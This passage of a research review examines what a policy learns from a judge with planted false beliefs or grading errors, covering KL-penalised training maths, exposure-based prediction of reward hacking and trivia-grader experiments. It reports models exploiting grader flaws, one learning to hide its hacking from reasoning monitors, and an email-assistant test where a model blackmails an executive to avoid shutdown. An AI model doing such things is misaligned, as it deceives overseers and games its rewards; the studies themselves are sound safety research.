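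The strict count is hard to interpret after the reinforcement learning. Before that training, a response that didn't mention the prompt was some evidence that the model took the claim as its own knowledge. But the training penalized mentioning the prompt, so the model might now leave it out either because it believes the claim more deeply or because it has become better at hiding the claim's source. Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge this.

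Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) describes this kind of concealment in a different setting, a small training run that put pressure on a model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes its figures on reward hacking (earning reward by exploiting flaws in the grading). Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without that pressure, mentions of hacking stayed about constant. The model had learned to talk less about its hacking, so someone who judged it by its reasoning would have thought it was hacking less.

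Tests that don't depend on naming the source are more informative about Sutradhar and Roger's model. When challenged, it maintained the claim in 55% of conversations after the reinforcement learning, up from 47% before. Hiding the source can't directly raise that score, so the belief may have become somewhat firmer. But the strict count rose much more, which suggests that a good part of that rise came from the model not mentioning the source.

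The falsity readout, which was not part of the reward, also became more informative. Its rank correlation with holding a claim under push-back went from 0.03 to −0.37, so the model was now more likely to give up claims with higher falsity scores. This is a reason to keep some measures out of training, although a model could still change its inner layers in ways the lens misses.

### One judge with many false beliefs

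Sutradhar and Roger did not use their model as a judge, but it would suit such an experiment. An experimenter could put "cakes bake at 450 °F" in the judge's tag for one run and a claim about Roman concrete for the next, without retraining the judge. The policy would never see the tag. The same judge with an empty tag would serve as a control, but a tag with a true claim about cakes would be a better control, because the two prompts would then differ only in the claim about cakes.

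The experimenter could also vary the error, giving the judge a false baking temperature of 450 °F in one run and 250 °F in another. If the temperatures in the policy's recipes changed to match the judge's belief, that would be strong evidence that the policy had learned them from the judge.

Using the same weights for both judges also keeps the training's side effects out of the comparison. One side effect was less blackmail in an existing test scenario, where a model working as an email assistant is given information that an executive plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair. The untrained Qwen3.6-27B blackmailed him in 121 of 240 runs, and the trained version did so in 33 of 240.

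Prompt-conditioned SDF causes less of the reality drift that Nutter and colleagues found in ordinary SDF. Sutradhar and Roger asked their models about invented minerals, rivers and companies. On average, the original Qwen3-8B gave these a probability of under 1% of being real, compared with 34% after ordinary SDF and 12% after prompt-conditioned SDF. A judge trained with prompt-conditioned SDF should therefore be less likely to reward made-up sources than one trained with ordinary SDF, though still more likely than one with no SDF training.

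The policy receives only the judge's verdicts, so the looser count, which includes responses that name the prompt, is the one that matters for predicting rewards. The 27B model scores 90% on that count, so it would be more useful to an experimenter than its strict score suggests. The reinforcement learning stage may not be worth the trouble for a judge, since its main purpose is to hide the source of the false fact.

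But the 90% was measured on questions rather than grading. The test closest to grading is push-back, which starts by asking whether a claim is accurate, and in that test the 8B model often abandoned the false claim. Egregious claims, such as the one about cakes, were also hard to install, as they are with ordinary SDF. An experimenter would have to measure the judge's belief rate for each claim on actual verdicts before using it to train anything.

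## What a policy learns when the judge's belief depends on wording

Two judges can have the same belief rate even if one leaks at random and the other leaks only on certain wordings. A policy can't influence random leaks, but when leaks depend on wording, it can learn to use whichever wording the judge rewards most.

### Four answers about a cake

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate a formula. A policy has to say how hot the oven should be for a cake. It can answer 350 °F or 450 °F, each in technical or plain wording. Before training, it gives 350 °F in technical wording 60% of the time, 350 °F in plain wording 35%, 450 °F in plain wording 4%, and 450 °F in technical wording 1%.

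When a KL penalty of weight β discourages drift from the starting policy, the best possible policy gives each answer this probability:

final probability = starting probability × exp(reward / β) ÷ Z

Z is the sum of starting probability × exp(reward / β) over all the answers, which makes the final probabilities add up to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the formula in a few lines. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the objective, so reward − β × log(final probability / starting probability) must be the same for every answer. Solving for the final probability gives the formula. The formula is much older than language models. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, control theorists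 derived it in the 2000s, and researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

Take a stable judge first, one that pays 0.9 for 450 °F and 0.1 for 350 °F in any wording. At β = 0.2, the multipliers are exp(4.5) ≈ 90.0 and exp(0.5) ≈ 1.65. The two answers at 450 °F start at 5% together and the two at 350 °F at 95%:

0.05 × 90.0 = 4.50 and 0.95 × 1.65 = 1.57, so the share of 450 °F is 4.50 / (4.50 + 1.57) ≈ 74%

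Now take a leaky judge that holds the false belief when the wording is plain and mostly goes by the truth when it is technical:

| Answer | Starting share | Reward | exp(reward / 0.2) | Product | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 °F, technical | 60% | 0.8 | 54.6 | 32.76 | 87.7% |
| 350 °F, plain | 35% | 0.2 | 2.7 | 0.95 | 2.5% |
| 450 °F, plain | 4% | 0.9 | 90.0 | 3.60 | 9.6% |
| 450 °F, technical | 1% | 0.3 | 4.5 | 0.04 | 0.1% |

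The policy now answers 450 °F only about 10% of the time, although a false answer still has the highest reward. Its reward is only 0.1 higher than that of 350 °F in technical wording, which starts out 15 times as common. At β = 0.2, this difference multiplies the false answer's odds by exp(0.5), or 1.65. At β = 0.02, it multiplies them by exp(5), or 148, and the false answer becomes the more common of the two.

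The last judge leaks at random. On 60% of calls it pays 1 for 450 °F and 0 for 350 °F, and on the other 40% it does the reverse. Only the average matters to the best policy, so this judge in effect pays 0.6 for 450 °F and 0.4 for 350 °F. The share of answers at 450 °F under each judge is:

| Judge | β = 0.2 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 74% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Leaks at random | 12.5% | 74% | 99.9% |
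| Leaks by wording | 10% | 33% | 91% |

The random judge at β = 0.05 gives the same result as the stable judge at β = 0.2, because the odds of 450 °F grow by a factor of exp(gap / β), where the gap is the difference in average reward between the two temperatures. Random leaks cut the gap from 0.8 to 0.2, so cutting β from 0.2 to 0.05 keeps gap / β at 4.

Training with the judge whose belief depends on wording also changes the policy's wording, so lowering β doesn't simply make this judge's effect match the stable judge's. Technical answers make up 63% of the policy's answers at 350 °F before training and 97% after training at β = 0.2. Training with the random judge leaves that share at 63%. At β = 0.02, the policy instead learns to use plain wording, which appears in 91% of all its answers.

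Testing the trained policy with only one style of wording could therefore be very misleading. At β = 0.2, the policy gives 450 °F in 79% of its plain answers and in about 0.1% of its technical ones. An experimenter would conclude that the policy had adopted the judge's belief if they asked only for plain recipes, and that the belief had no effect if they asked only for technical instructions.

### Which trait grows

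When the penalty is strong, a simpler comparison predicts the direction of these changes. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that under weak optimisation, a trait becomes more common if the starting policy's answers with the trait get higher rewards on average than those without it. The paper focuses on agreement with a user's false belief, but the result applies to any trait.

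The leaky judge gives the starting policy's answers an average grade of 0.78 when they say 450 °F and 0.58 when they say 350 °F, a gap of 0.20. Technical answers average 0.79 and plain ones 0.27, a gap of 0.52. Training should therefore make both 450 °F and technical wording more common, and it does. At β = 0.2, the share of answers that say 450 °F rises by about 5 percentage points, and the share with technical wording rises by 27. An experimenter could measure both gaps before training by having the judge grade a sample of the policy's answers and sorting the grades by claim and by wording.

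Shapira and colleagues also show that the comparison can fail under stronger optimisation, when a few rare answers with very high rewards dominate. This happens in the cake example if two starting shares are swapped, so that the policy writes 450 °F in technical wording 4% of the time and in plain wording 1%. Answers at 450 °F then earn only 0.42 on average, less than those at 350 °F, and at β = 0.2 their share falls from 5% to 3%. But their share rises to 11% at β = 0.05 and to 71% at β = 0.02. In a short or heavily penalised run, the judge would therefore seem to be steering the policy towards the truth, even though a longer or less penalised run would move it towards the false answer.

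Their experiments support the simpler rule. For questions in which a user states a false belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, and scored them with public reward models. Agreement scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. They then drew several answers from a model and kept the one with the highest score. Drawing more answers made agreement more common on the questions where it scored higher on average, and rarer on the others. This test selects among a model's answers without training it, so it supports the direction of the effect but not the exact shares given by the formula.

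The formula describes an ideal end point. Real training stops early and works from a limited sample of answers. An answer that a policy gives 4% of the time has only a 28% chance of appearing at least once if the policy writes eight answers to a question, as Yue and Vance's did.

### Random leaks slow the lesson

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed what happens when a grader makes random errors and there is no KL penalty. The outcome depends on one number:

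J = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

If J is above zero, the policy eventually learns to give right answers, and errors in the reward only slow this down. If J is below zero, it learns to give wrong ones, and at zero the reward doesn't push it either way. Rad and colleagues tested this by flipping rewards at random while training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python code. As predicted, the model switched from learning to unlearning at zero.

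A judge that holds the cake belief on a random 60% of calls accepts the true temperature 40% of the time and the false one 60%, so J is −0.2. Without a penalty, it should eventually teach the falsehood as completely as a judge that never leaks. A judge that holds the belief on a random 40% of calls should eventually teach the truth. When the belief rate is near 50%, a small error in measuring it could lead an experimenter to predict the wrong outcome.

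A KL penalty changes the end point of training as well as its speed. Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, that under such a penalty Rad and colleagues' analysis predicts a final mix of right and wrong answers that depends on J. This agrees with the cake example, where training against the random judge stops at 12.5% when β is 0.2.

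Models differ in how much random error they tolerate. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the rewards were flipped on 40% of questions, which leaves the same gap of 0.2 as our random judge. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.85% under correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of rewards were flipped, although J was still well above zero. The theory is therefore a better guide to the direction of learning than to how much a particular model will improve.

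### Leaks by wording teach a wording

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random grading errors with errors that depend on how an answer is written. Their models solved sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program with access to the correct results graded the answers, and the researchers added one error at a time to its grading.

With correct grading, Qwen3-1.7B reached 85.6% on new sums. It still reached 82.2% when the grader also accepted a random half of all wrong answers. It reached 64.3% when the grader accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", and 0.6% when the word was "python".

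The two words had such different effects because the model learned a whole style of answer along with each word. With "Certainly", it opened with the word and then mostly calculated as before. With "python", it wrote something that looked like a program, followed by an invented output. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with "conditional advantage", which is how far above or below average a correct grader scores the answers containing a phrase. Rewarding a phrase does the most damage when the phrase is common at the start and its conditional advantage is negative.

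Another of their graders rejected every answer in English, right or wrong. Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese, and then its arithmetic improved. OLMo3-7B, a model from a different developer, inserted repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both models changed how they wrote but still tried to get the sums right. Our leaky judge is similar because it gives a high reward for the true temperature only if the policy presents it in technical wording.

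Errors can also be partly random and partly tied to wording. Egashira and colleagues applied the "python" error only 80% of the time the word appeared. Training was much slower than with correct grading, but neither model collapsed completely. Qwen3-1.7B started to collapse but began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the models no longer exploited the error and learned almost as well as with correct grading.

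A judge with a planted belief might be unreliable in the same way, accepting 450 °F in plain wording only half the time. If we lower the reward for that answer from 0.9 to 0.5 in the cake example and leave the other rewards unchanged, 350 °F in technical wording has the highest reward. The share of 450 °F answers then drops from 5% to under 2% at β = 0.2, and lowering β reduces it further. The judge would train the policy away from the falsehood even though it would still act on the planted belief in many of its verdicts.

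What the model learns also depends on how often the phrase appears before training. Egashira and colleagues rewarded two phrases with nearly the same negative conditional advantage. One appeared in 12.8% of the model's answers at the start, and training on it reduced the true reward to 0.02 out of 1 because the model began repeating its instructions. The other appeared in 5.9% of answers at the start, and the model stopped using it and reached a true reward of 0.89.

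### Exposure

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (November 2026), Lyu, Zhao and Qin used this dependence on frequency to make a prediction that researchers can make before training. They used real judges with errors of their own. The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, solved maths problems with whole-number answers, and a judge compared each answer with a reference.

Lyu and colleagues studied 14 patterns of answer that contain no mathematics and should never pass, ranging from meaningless characters to bare assertions that the answer is correct. Some judges accept them surprisingly often. The prediction rests on a pattern's exposure:

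exposure = answers per training step × share of answers that follow the pattern × judge's false-positive rate for it

A pattern's exposure is the expected number of rewards it earns per step at the start of training. One pattern made up 2.13% of a policy's answers, and the judge accepted it 61% of the time. With 256 answers per step, its exposure was 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 ≈ 3.3. The judge accepted another pattern 90% of the time, but it appeared in only 0.59% of the policy's answers, so its exposure was about 1.4. The policy exploited the first pattern by step 60.

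On its own, this policy almost never produces such answers; Lyu and colleagues found only 19 among 174,760 responses. They therefore fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some of them with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and the shares rotated across three versions of the policy. This let them vary how often the policy produced each pattern without changing the judges' false-positive rates.

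The 36 main runs used seven judges and lasted 300 steps each, without a KL penalty. A gold check, hidden from the policy and the judge, determined which answers were correct. A pattern counted as exploited once the rate of wrong answers of that kind accepted by the judge had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests.

In 12 of the 36 runs, the policy learned to exploit a pattern. In all 12, the pattern it exploited first was the one with the highest exposure, which is a pattern's false-positive rate multiplied by its frequency. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only six of these runs and the highest frequency in only two. In five, it had neither.

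The twelve runs started from three versions of the policy, so they are not twelve independent tests. Lyu and colleagues added six runs, each with its own starting policy and only two patterns. They chose each pair of patterns so that exposure predicted one and either frequency or the false-positive rate predicted the other, and they recorded their predictions before training. Exposure predicted the correct pattern in all six runs.

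In four other runs, the researchers blocked one pattern with a rule, and the prediction was wrong in one of them. In that run, the pattern with the highest remaining exposure had a false-positive rate of 30%, but the judge accepted 26% of the policy's answers overall. Using the pattern therefore earned barely more reward than an ordinary attempt at the problem, and the policy did not adopt it.

The false-positive rate was still a good guide to which patterns were at risk of being exploited. In random pairs of one exploited and one unexploited pattern from the 24 runs with the four main judges, the exploited pattern had the higher exposure 97% of the time and the higher false-positive rate 94% of the time. A judge's overall accuracy was a misleading guide to risk. On hard problems, the policy exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but exploited the model that judge was built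 from, which had 93.3% accuracy, in only one.

Exposure also predicted roughly when exploitation would begin. Each exploited pattern had received between 234 and 804 rewards beforehand, so a pattern with twice the exposure tended to be exploited after about half as many steps. In the main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 was exploited within the 300 steps.

### Why hard prompts matter

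All twelve cases of exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. None occurred on problems it had solved five to seven times, even for patterns with exposure as high as 9.4.

The explanation is that training in these runs divides each answer's lead over its group's average by the spread of the group's rewards. If the judge accepts a share q of eight answers, each accepted answer receives an advantage of

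√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

If the judge accepts only one of eight answers, that answer gets an advantage of about 2.5. If it accepts six, each accepted answer gets about 0.5. The vulnerable judges accepted around a fifth of answers to hard problems and nearly two thirds of answers to easy ones, so an accepted trick had about 2.6 times as much effect on hard problems as on easy ones. The hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources, which could have contributed to the result, although the difference in acceptance remained among problems from a single source.

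None of these patterns is a planted belief, so applying the result to one is an inference. A "hard" question here would be one on which the judge rejects most of the policy's answers. If we treat the rewards in the cake example as chances of acceptance, the stable judge accepts only 14% of the starting policy's answers, because nearly all of them say 350 °F, and an accepted answer has an advantage of about 2.3. The judge that leaks by wording accepts 59%, mostly true answers in technical wording, and an accepted answer has an advantage of about 0.8. The leaks therefore make the question easy, and each reward for 450 °F has about a third as much effect as it does with the stable judge.

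Exposure carries over more directly. In the cake example, 450 °F has an exposure of 0.04 × 0.9 = 3.6% of answers in plain wording and 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.3% in technical wording. If all 256 answers in a training step were about cakes, the plain wording would earn about nine rewards per step and the technical wording fewer than one. We should therefore expect the policy to learn the plainly worded falsehood first.

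But the tricks in Lyu and colleagues' study work on any problem, while a policy can earn rewards from the cake belief only on questions about cakes. If one question in twenty is about cakes, the exposure of the plain falsehood falls from about nine rewards per step to less than 0.5. The threshold of 1.92 comes from one small policy and 300 steps of training, so an exposure below it doesn't rule out that a policy will learn a planted belief. An experimenter could still sample the policy's answers on the planted topic, grade them with the judge and compare the exposures of different wordings.

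### Later takeovers

Exposure describes the start of training, and the pattern the policy exploits first doesn't always stay dominant. In six runs, counting the additional ones, the policy later exploited a second pattern, which the judge accepted more often than the first in every case.

A pattern becomes more common when the judge accepts it at a higher rate than the average for its group. Early on, most answers are honest attempts that fail, so the average is low and several patterns can exceed it. The one with the highest exposure grows fastest. Once it fills most of each group, the average approaches its own acceptance rate, and only a pattern with a higher rate can still grow.

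The policy must also still be producing that pattern. In three of the four additional runs where the less frequent pattern had the higher false-positive rate, the policy began exploiting it 10, 20 or 130 steps after the first pattern and had switched to it by step 300. In the fourth, the policy had stopped producing the less frequent pattern, so it kept exploiting the first.

The judge that leaks by wording could produce a similar sequence, though nobody has tested this with a planted belief. The average reward starts at 0.59, and two answers earn more than that, 350 °F in technical wording (0.8) and 450 °F in plain wording (0.9). The first is far more common and would soon fill most groups, raising the average towards 0.8. Only 450 °F in plain wording would then earn more than the average. Without a KL penalty, the policy could become more truthful and more technical for a long time, then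 switch to the plain falsehood. If it had stopped producing the plain falsehood before the switch could happen, it would stay truthful. Of two runs with the same judge, one could therefore end truthful and the other false by chance.

### A known bias and its twin judge

To follow such changes during training, an experimenter needs to know what each answer would have earned without the judge's error. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built this comparison into the reward. One judge scores each answer from 0 to 1 against a rubric, which is a list of criteria. A second judge looks only for a feature that the researchers chose, such as self-praise. The policy receives

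reward = first judge's score + 0.5 × b

where b is 1 if the second judge finds the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Both judges are Qwen3.5-27B. The first judge may have biases of its own, but the researchers know exactly how much reward comes from the bias they added.

They trained Qwen3-4B on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions, with one of four biases in each run. Exploitation began when the bonus made up a noticeable part of the average reward and the feature had also become common among the highest-scoring answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues applied 12 combinations of thresholds and took the starting step that came up most often:

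| Task | Feature that earns the bonus | Odds ratio | Exploitation begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Friendly closing tone | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |
| Instructions | Friendly closing tone | – | Not observed |
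| Health | Fixed format | – | Not observed |

The odds ratio is above 1 if the feature was more common in good answers than in poor ones during the first 60 steps, and below 1 if it was less common. Wang, Hao and colleagues conclude that policies find a bias sooner when its feature tends to accompany good answers, because the first judge's score then also reinforces the feature.

The table fits this fairly well, but their additional runs don't. They repeated the health run with particular words and the instruction run with a fixed format, using bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. With both bonuses, the format had the higher odds ratio, yet the policy exploited it 183 or 192 steps later than the words. Measuring the odds ratio over the first 30 steps of the original runs also reverses the order of the words and the format. With only six cases of exploitation on two tasks, the relationship is at best a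 plausible hypothesis.

Low exposure could also explain the two runs without exploitation. The bonus is the same whenever the feature appears, but how often the policy produces the feature varies. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that both features were too rare for the policy to discover in the time available, but they didn't test this.

Exploitation began earlier with larger bonuses. In the health run with particular words, it began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, at step 91 with 0.5 and at step 70 with 1.0. In the run with a fixed format, the size of the bonus had almost no effect on how fast the feature spread once it was established. The feature took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers at every bonus size. The format may have been hard for the policy to produce, since it succeeded in only 66% of attempts when asked directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

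Policies that exploited the biases also lost some skill. On a separate health test, training without a bias raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. This supports the researchers' claim that the policies were giving up quality for the bonus. A small check of the first judge also supports the claim. Two of the researchers graded answers from 24 points in training, and their grades differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average, much less than the bonus of 0.5.

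The same design would work for a planted belief. An experimenter could score every answer with both the mistaken judge and an otherwise identical judge without the belief, and use only the mistaken judge's score as the reward. Hofstätter and colleagues compared two such judges on their trained policies, but comparing them at every training step would also show when the policy changes. Wang, Hao and colleagues' bonus never lowers a reward, whereas a judge that believes in 450 °F also gives true answers less reward.

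This makes the average difference hard to interpret. Suppose the clean twin in the cake example gives 0.9 for 350 °F and 0.1 for 450 °F. Before training, the judge whose belief depends on wording scores the policy 0.27 lower than the clean twin does on average. After training at β = 0.2, it scores the policy only 0.03 lower, although 90% of the policy's answers still say 350 °F. Most of the change comes from the policy's move to technical wording, where the two judges nearly agree. An experimenter who looked only at the average could wrongly conclude that the policy had adopted the false belief. To avoid this mistake, the experimenter would have to record the temperature and the wording of each answer separately.

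## What a policy learns from errors set by hand

A judge with a planted belief accepts a false answer, rejects the true one and leaks on some questions. An experimenter who sets the verdicts by hand can change one of these errors without changing the others. Yue and Vance did this in November 2026, as part of a study of 814 training runs.

The policies, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answered trivia questions from memory or said "I don't know". A typical run trained the policy on 750 questions, about five times each, and tested it on about 750 new ones. For grading, each run used an answer key, a grader with errors placed by hand, a judge model of about the policy's size, or the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5.

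### When answering pays

An accepted answer scored 1, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering had a higher expected score than "I don't know" only if the grader was more likely than not to accept the answer. Even a policy that knows the right answer does better to say "I don't know" if the grader usually rejects that answer.

At the usual threshold of 0.5, the judges accepted so many answers that policies learned to answer nearly everything. Yue and Vance therefore raised the threshold until a judge accepted a chosen share of the untrained policy's answers. They call these settings cuts. At the key-matched cut, a judge accepts as many answers as the answer key does. For the Qwen3.5-9B judge and the Llama policy, the cuts on PopQA, one of the three question sets, worked out as follows:

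| Cut | Threshold | Answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 | 80% | 13% | 49% |
| Key-matched | 0.80 | 64% | 26% | 18% |
| 50% | 0.94 | 49% | 42% | 6% |
| 35% | 0.98 | 37% | 56% | 2% |

A strict grader has to reject right answers even if it knows everything. If a share ρ of the answers is right and the grader accepts a smaller share A, then

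share of right answers rejected ≥ 1 − A/ρ

Llama's answers were right 83% of the time, and the judge accepted 37% of them. Any grader with that acceptance rate must reject at least 55% of the right answers, and this judge rejected 56%, so its low acceptance rate explains how many right answers it rejected but not which ones.

### Wrong answers stay with their question

The grader that accepts a fixed 35% of wrong answers, chosen by a hash, has no pattern for a policy to learn. After policies were trained against it, it accepted 83–85% of their wrong answers to training questions, but 35–36% of their wrong answers to new questions, which is the rate expected by chance. The policies had memorised which wrong answers the grader accepted for individual training questions.

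The accepted wrong answers came from the policies' own earlier guesses. When the untrained Qwen policy had given a wrong answer in two to seven of 32 samples, that answer became its final one in 26% of cases if the grader accepted it and 0.5% if the grader did not. With a lenient judge, policies memorised accepted wrong answers mainly by seeing the same questions repeatedly, and 100 extra training steps without more repeats made almost no difference.

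Real judges had a similar effect. A judge accepted its own policy's wrong answers more often than other judges did, by 34 percentage points on training questions and 3 points on new questions.

In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) tracked false statements that six open models made while reasoning towards a correct, rewarded answer. The models' recall of these statements rose by 4.83 points on average, compared with 0.17 for false statements about questions outside the training set. Recall rose almost as much when the model had retracted the statement before answering. A policy that reasons at length can therefore learn a falsehood even when its final answer is right. The recall test was multiple choice, so it doesn't show how often a model would state the falsehood unprompted.

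Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied small coding models trained with tests that accepted the same wrong programs every time. Training with these tests instead of much more thorough ones lowered the pass rate on new tasks by only 0.20 points. Unlike the trivia policies, the coding models didn't produce more of the accepted wrong programs during training. Untrained models already wrote the same wrong programs, so the reward seems to have selected existing mistakes without teaching new ones.

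Policies also learn little of what a grader knows about individual answers. Yue and Vance compared each trained policy with a simple rule applied to the untrained one: sample 32 answers to each question and refuse the questions on which the answers agree least. Policies trained with the answer key or Sonnet chose which questions to answer no better than this rule did. The graders' knowledge corrected about one answer per hundred new questions. An experimenter therefore shouldn't expect a clean judge's correct verdicts to make a policy more knowledgeable, since they too have little effect on new questions.

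The form of an answer carries over to new questions. In all eight runs with a grader that accepted long wrong answers, the policy wrote long answers to them. In a more extreme case, a smaller policy trained without a KL penalty gave the same invented sentence in reply to 590 of 718 new questions, because its judge accepted that sentence.

### Twelve verdicts about former states

Yue and Vance wrote new questions about 270 former states and 65 present-day ones to see what the policies had learned from the judges' doubts about the capitals of former states. Before training, Llama could name the capitals of 187 of the former states and all 65 present-day ones.

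The PopQA training set had 17 questions about the capitals of former states, and the policies answered 12 of them correctly. At the 35% cut, the Qwen judge rejected 11 of Llama's 12 correct answers. After training, the policy refused 98% of questions about former capitals it had known, but only 1% of those about present-day ones.

That result doesn't isolate the twelve verdicts, because the judge also rejected many other answers. The researchers therefore copied the Mistral judge's rejections at the 35% cut and changed only the verdicts on the twelve. Each figure below is the average of two runs:

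| Right answers rejected, out of 12 | Former capitals Llama refuses | Former capitals Qwen refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

Strictness contributes to these losses. When the researchers graded with the answer key but rejected some right answers at random, Llama policies with the same overall refusal rate also refused about half of the questions about former capitals.

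The result was cleaner with a more lenient grader. The researchers copied the Qwen judge's rejections at the key-matched cut, again changing only the twelve verdicts. Llama refused 5% of the former capitals it had known when the grader accepted all twelve answers (0% to 13% across three runs), and 90% when the grader rejected all twelve (79% to 100% across three runs).

A grader's verdicts on similar questions also affect what a policy learns. One grader rejected whole types of question but accepted every answer about capitals, and the policies trained against it refused at most 2% of questions about former capitals. Another rejected about as many answers, but at random, including eight of the twelve and two thirds of Llama's other right answers about capitals. Trained against this grader, Llama refused 95% of questions about former capitals and 60% of those about present-day ones. Llama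 seems to separate the two groups only when the grader accepts one and rejects the other.

This kind of learning didn't require repetition. Policies that saw 3,840 questions once each learned a strict judge's rejections about as well as policies that saw 750 questions five times each.

### The answers are still there

To test whether the policies had forgotten the capitals, Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know" and made each policy give another answer. Llama, trained with the Qwen judge at the 35% cut, then correctly named 94% of the capitals it had refused to give. The figure was 95% in the hand-set runs that copied the Mistral judge and rejected all twelve answers. An experimenter who saw only the refusals could easily conclude that training had erased the knowledge.

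However, a policy that learns to refuse can also lose knowledge. On NQ-open, the set of search-engine questions, the answer key was too narrow and rejected 37–39% of right answers, regardless of the kind of question. Four of six Qwen runs ended up refusing every question. When forced to answer, these policies were right on 4% of new questions, compared with 26% before training.

### Beyond the judge

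The policies often turned a judge's tendency into a near-rule. At the 35% cut, the OLMo judge would have rejected 84% of Llama's right answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. After training with this judge, Llama refused 89% of the questions about capitals of former states and 5% of those about capitals of present-day ones. It even refused most of the former-state questions on which the judge would have accepted its right answer.

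Llama also rounded error rates down. At the key-matched cut, the same judge rejected 44% of right answers about former states, but Llama refused only 7%. The reward for "I don't know" may explain part of this, since refusing earns more than answering only if the judge rejects more than half of the answers. In a separate test, rejecting 80% of right answers to one type of question raised refusals on new questions of that type by 39 points, while rejecting 50% raised them by 10.

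A majority vote among five judges didn't prevent the loss. Judges from different developers tend to reject the same right answers, so a jury that accepted 35% of answers still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve. The policies trained with this jury refused 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the former capitals. A more lenient jury would have rejected only two to four of the twelve, but the researchers didn't train a policy with it.

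Overall accuracy and refusal rates would not have revealed the problem. In the lenient hand-set runs, Llama refused 8% of ordinary new questions when the grader accepted the twelve answers and 6% when it rejected them, even though the second run lost a whole category. To find such a loss, an experimenter has to count refusals separately for each kind of question.

Yue and Vance also used a grader with no beliefs of its own. It rewarded a policy for giving the answer that at least 20 of 32 samples drawn from it before training had agreed on, and for refusing when there was no such answer. These policies did about as well as those trained with the answer key in five of six combinations of policy and question set. They refused 9–11% of the former capitals. No judge was involved, so this loss must come from the policy's own uncertainty.

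### One false fact or a kind of question

The researchers put the different errors on one scale by dividing each error's effect on new questions by its effect on training questions:

| What the grader does | Transfer to new questions |
|---|---|
| Accepts wrong answers chosen by a hash | 0.01 |
| Rejects right answers on a random half of each type of question | 0.04 |
| Accepts wrong answers that other judges reject | 0.09 |
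| Rejects the right answers a strict judge doubts | 0.17–0.27 |
| Accepts long wrong answers | 0.67 |
| Rejects most right answers to eight types of question | 0.77–0.87 |

A policy learns a grader's errors when it can tell from the question or its own answer where they apply. Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude in their survey that the harm depends less on how often a grader errs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the error.

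Nobody has repeated these runs with a planted belief, so we can only infer what would happen with one. Suppose one of 750 training questions asks how hot the oven should be for a cake, and the judge accepts only 450 °F. If the policy sometimes gives that answer, it will probably memorise it for that question. But it may still recommend 350 °F in a recipe, or assume it when estimating a bakery's energy use. A test that repeated the training question would then make the false belief look much more general than it was.

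A leak that follows a category could have a wider effect. For example, a judge might apply the cake belief to home baking but go by the truth when a question mentions a professional bakery. A policy could learn this boundary from a few verdicts and apply it to cakes that never appeared in training. If the judge instead leaked on a random half of the questions in each group, the policy would have no boundary to learn.

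The policy's behavior inside that boundary depends on its options. An untrained policy that nearly always says 350 °F would earn a reward close to 0 on home-baking questions, while "I don't know" would earn 0.5. The policy might therefore learn to refuse these questions long before it learned to answer 450 °F. An experimenter who wants to know whether falsehoods spread should leave out the reward for refusing, or at least count refusals separately from false answers.

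There is less evidence about false answers than about refusals. On two of the three question sets, strict judges accepted too few wrong answers to show whether accepting them affected how policies handled new questions. On the third, policies answered more of the new questions on which only their own judge would have accepted the wrong answer. They had learned which questions were worth answering, but not a particular falsehood. A direct comparison found no clear difference in how far false rejections and false acceptances carry over to new questions, but its margin of error was wide.

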